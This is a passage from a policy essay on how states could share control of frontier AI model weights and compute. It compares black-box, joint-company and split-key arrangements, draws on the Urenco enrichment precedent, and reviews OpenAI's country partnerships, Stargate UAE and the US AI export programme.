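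Partners can share decisions about how a model is used without each having a copy. Keeping the weights with one party makes them harder to steal, because fewer people can reach them. There is also a good reason to let that party stop the model by itself. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer could withdraw it within hours, while a committee of governments might argue for weeks. But the need for speed in an emergency doesn't justify giving the developer sole control over how the model is used.

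### Three partners and one model

Suppose state A's leading AI company has the weights and training methods. B hosts the cluster and supplies its electricity. C pays for most of the chips in return for a share of the capacity. The partners could organise this in three ways.

Under a plain black box, A keeps a copy of the weights at home and runs an encrypted copy in protected hardware at B's site. B and C send queries to the encrypted copy.

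If the partners set up a separate technology company, A moves the weights, methods and researchers into it and all three partners own it, much as Urenco did with ETC. The three governments supervise the company and must all agree before the weights leave the partnership.

With split keys, the partners store the weights only in encrypted form and divide the decryption key between them, so that any two parts recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Say the key is 7. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

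y = 7 + 3x

A receives the point (1, 10), B receives (2, 13) and C receives (3, 16). A and B can draw the line through their two points and read off the key, 7, where it crosses the vertical axis. A can't do this alone, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real keys are enormous numbers, and the arithmetic is slightly different so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. If the partners want to require all three to agree, the computer can use a curve that takes three points to determine.

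| Who can | Plain black box | Separate technology company | Split keys, any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the next model | A | The company | Whoever has the methods, but building on the current weights takes two partners |
| Run the model | A anywhere; B and C only through A's service | The company, for all three | Any two partners together |
| Copy the weights | A | The company's cleared staff, though exports need all three governments | Any two partners together |
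| Shut the model down at B's site | A by withholding keys, B by cutting the power | The company, or B by cutting the power | Any two partners by refusing the key, or B by cutting the power |

C is the weakest partner in a plain black box because it can only stop paying on its own, which has little effect once it has bought the chips. Split keys give C real influence, since A and B each need one other partner.

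A refusal to supply the key only takes effect when the machines next need it. The partners could program the loading software to erase the key every day and request it again, but then a failed network connection might also stop the service.

The main weakness of split keys is that A, which developed the model, may have another copy of it. No inspection can prove that A has deleted every other copy. Split keys therefore restrain A only if the partners train the model on the shared cluster and split the key from the start. Even then, A's researchers could train a similar model elsewhere.

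### If B seizes the site or A withdraws

If B seized the site and the hardware protection held, B would get the chips and an encrypted file under all three arrangements. A would lose least under a plain black box, since it could serve its users from its own copy. C would lose the chips it had paid for and would get answers only if A chose to supply them. A jointly owned company could move its service to another site, but any engineers it had in B might be unable to leave. With split keys, A and C could restart the service from an encrypted copy stored elsewhere. They should then re-encrypt that copy under a new key and destroy their parts of the old one, which would leave B's file permanently locked.

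If A withdrew from a plain black-box arrangement, B and C would still have a cluster, but they could run only an open-weight model or one of their own on it. A separate company would keep its weights and staff, but if its offices were in A, A's government could still stop it with export controls. Split keys would protect B and C best at first, because they could keep running the existing model without A's permission. But they would get no new models or security fixes from A, and within months an open-weight model might be as good as the one they had kept.

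Splitting the key protects the weights but not the chips, so after a seizure B could use them to train something else. Ansari describes a proposal to build thousands of small security blocks into each chip. The blocks would count down a usage allowance and check for a valid licence. If each licence needed two partners' signatures, B could not use captured chips for long. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips had the feature.

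### Which rights could carry over from enrichment

**Guaranteed supply.** Under the Cardiff Agreement, ETC's owners can ask for as many centrifuges as they certify they need. AI partners would need a fixed share of the capacity and a right to each new model, perhaps within a month of A's own agencies receiving it. A guarantee that covered only the current model would soon be of little use. A promise alone would not be enough, as Ukraine found at Angarsk. B and C would also need an encrypted copy of each model, and enough parts of the key to decrypt it, held outside A's control.

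**Equal treatment.** The Cardiff governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between its customers. B and C would need to check that they were not getting a weaker model than A's own agencies. Protected hardware at each site could report a fingerprint of the weights, and B and C could compare the fingerprints to check whether everyone was using the same file. This would not show whether A had a better model that it kept to itself.

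**Joint consent to exports.** The three governments could agree that all of them must approve before anyone publishes the weights or sends them to a fourth country. A would probably refuse to apply this rule to queries, because its company would then need the partners' permission to serve each foreign customer. The partners would also need rules on what each may do with the model at home. In the Cardiff negotiations, France accepted a cap on enrichment that Britain did not. If only B and C accept limits on military use, the agreement will make A's advantage permanent.

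**Terms for leaving.** The Cardiff secrecy rules continue to apply after a government withdraws. AI partners would also have to keep the service running when one of them leaves. A could leave its part of the key with the others, B could supply power while they moved, and C could recover some of its money. The notice period should be long enough to build a replacement. Three months would be of little use, since Stargate UAE, a large cluster in Abu Dhabi that its partners announced in May 2025, was still under construction 18 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

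### What existing AI deals provide

The deals that governments and companies have made so far are much closer to a plain black box than to ETC or split keys. The table summarises their published terms as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI's country partnerships | UAE campus | US export programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Depends on the deal | Probably the Emirati company G42 at Stargate UAE | Each bidder must say |
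| Where the weights sit | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on the package |
| Who may use the capacity | Depends on the deal, but OpenAI approves all access to its models | US cloud companies and approved providers | Foreign governments and companies that buy a package |
| Who can switch it off | Not specified, but OpenAI decides which models to deploy | Not specified, but American companies operate it | Depends on the package, but the US government can refuse chip licences |

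OpenAI (2025) offers governments help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their country, and a start-up fund. In return, the governments invest in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre project. In its security terms, OpenAI states that nobody will get access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. It also assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A government could therefore help pay for a data centre and still not get the newest model. It can adapt ChatGPT's language and tone but cannot override OpenAI's binding rules for its models, according to *Our approach to localization*.

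According to OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the partnerships also include the company's open-weight models. These differ from the rest of the offer because a government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever happens to the partnership.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the roles of both B and C. It hosts the campus and has agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which covers the whole campus, reserves the computing capacity for very large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Stargate cluster there, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's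 website. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the cluster's chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, G42 is not free to use its own chips as it likes.

The United States can also watch how the chips are used. G42 is testing a system that would show American partners in real time who is using them, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy promises cryptographic tracking of every workload, which would reveal far more than inspectors can see in an enrichment plant. But the UAE gets no matching view of OpenAI's models.

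The UAE's cooperation has brought it better terms. In July 2026 the US made the UAE government and approved companies eligible for chips without individual licences, citing the UAE's support for American security interests (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that access still depends on approval of each entity. A government that gets access as a reward for political support could lose it after a disagreement.

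Hosting has brought risks too. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE began replacing it with smaller, hardened sites. Spreading out the machines makes them harder to destroy in one attack, but it also means more buildings where someone could tamper with them.

The US export programme promotes complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a model's owner to be at least 51% American, with exceptions for open-weight models that an American company supports and for a foreign "national champion" selling in its home country. The benefits listed in the call go to the sellers, who are still not guaranteed an export licence. The programme received 78 applications,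 according to International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages and promised them faster export reviews.

On the same day, the same department imposed new licence requirements for advanced AI chips on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It issued the rule without prior notice or comment and gave companies with sales in progress 90 days to obtain licences. Singapore had already joined Pax Silica, an American economic security initiative whose members the UAE Embassy presents as trusted partners. The United States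 may be right about smuggling, but a partner planning a cluster that will take years to build has to allow for the terms changing within three months.

### Whether assured access replaces a national programme

Belfield thinks access to chips could persuade states to accept international oversight. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The UAE's example seems to support his view, since the country has accepted close monitoring in return for chips. Its ambassador in Washington also said of American technology, "We are not hedging", but he was speaking to the supplier and had good reason to sound committed.

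Marietje Schaake, a technology policy scholar at Stanford, expects access on these terms to make countries dependent. In her Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, she notes that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, and that Ukraine lost access to satellite images from an American company while Washington was pressing it to negotiate. She fears that partner countries will also lose expertise at home. Her claim that OpenAI will own everything from the data centres upwards does not fit the UAE, where G42 probably owns the chips. But her examples show that owning equipment helps little when someone else controls the service.

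Dependence could discourage a national programme by drawing away the people who would run it, or it could frighten a government into starting one. The United States denied the bomb to two wartime allies, Britain, which tested its own in 1952, and Canada, which never built one. Denial seems to matter most to states that already want an independent capability and can afford it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also wants to work with countries that cannot pay for large data centres. Such countries are unlikely to start a frontier programme, however badly a supplier treats them.

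Reliable access probably matters more to a partner than seeing inside the technology. Orano has firm supply rights and has apparently not developed its own centrifuge. But Kazakhstan, which has no comparable rights at Angarsk, is still considering other ways to secure enrichment. Britain's plan to train its own model is also a response to the risk of losing access.

An AI partner can also hedge more cheaply than an enrichment customer, by buying access to the best model while a small national team adapts an open-weight one. Even a good agreement may therefore shrink national programmes without ending them.
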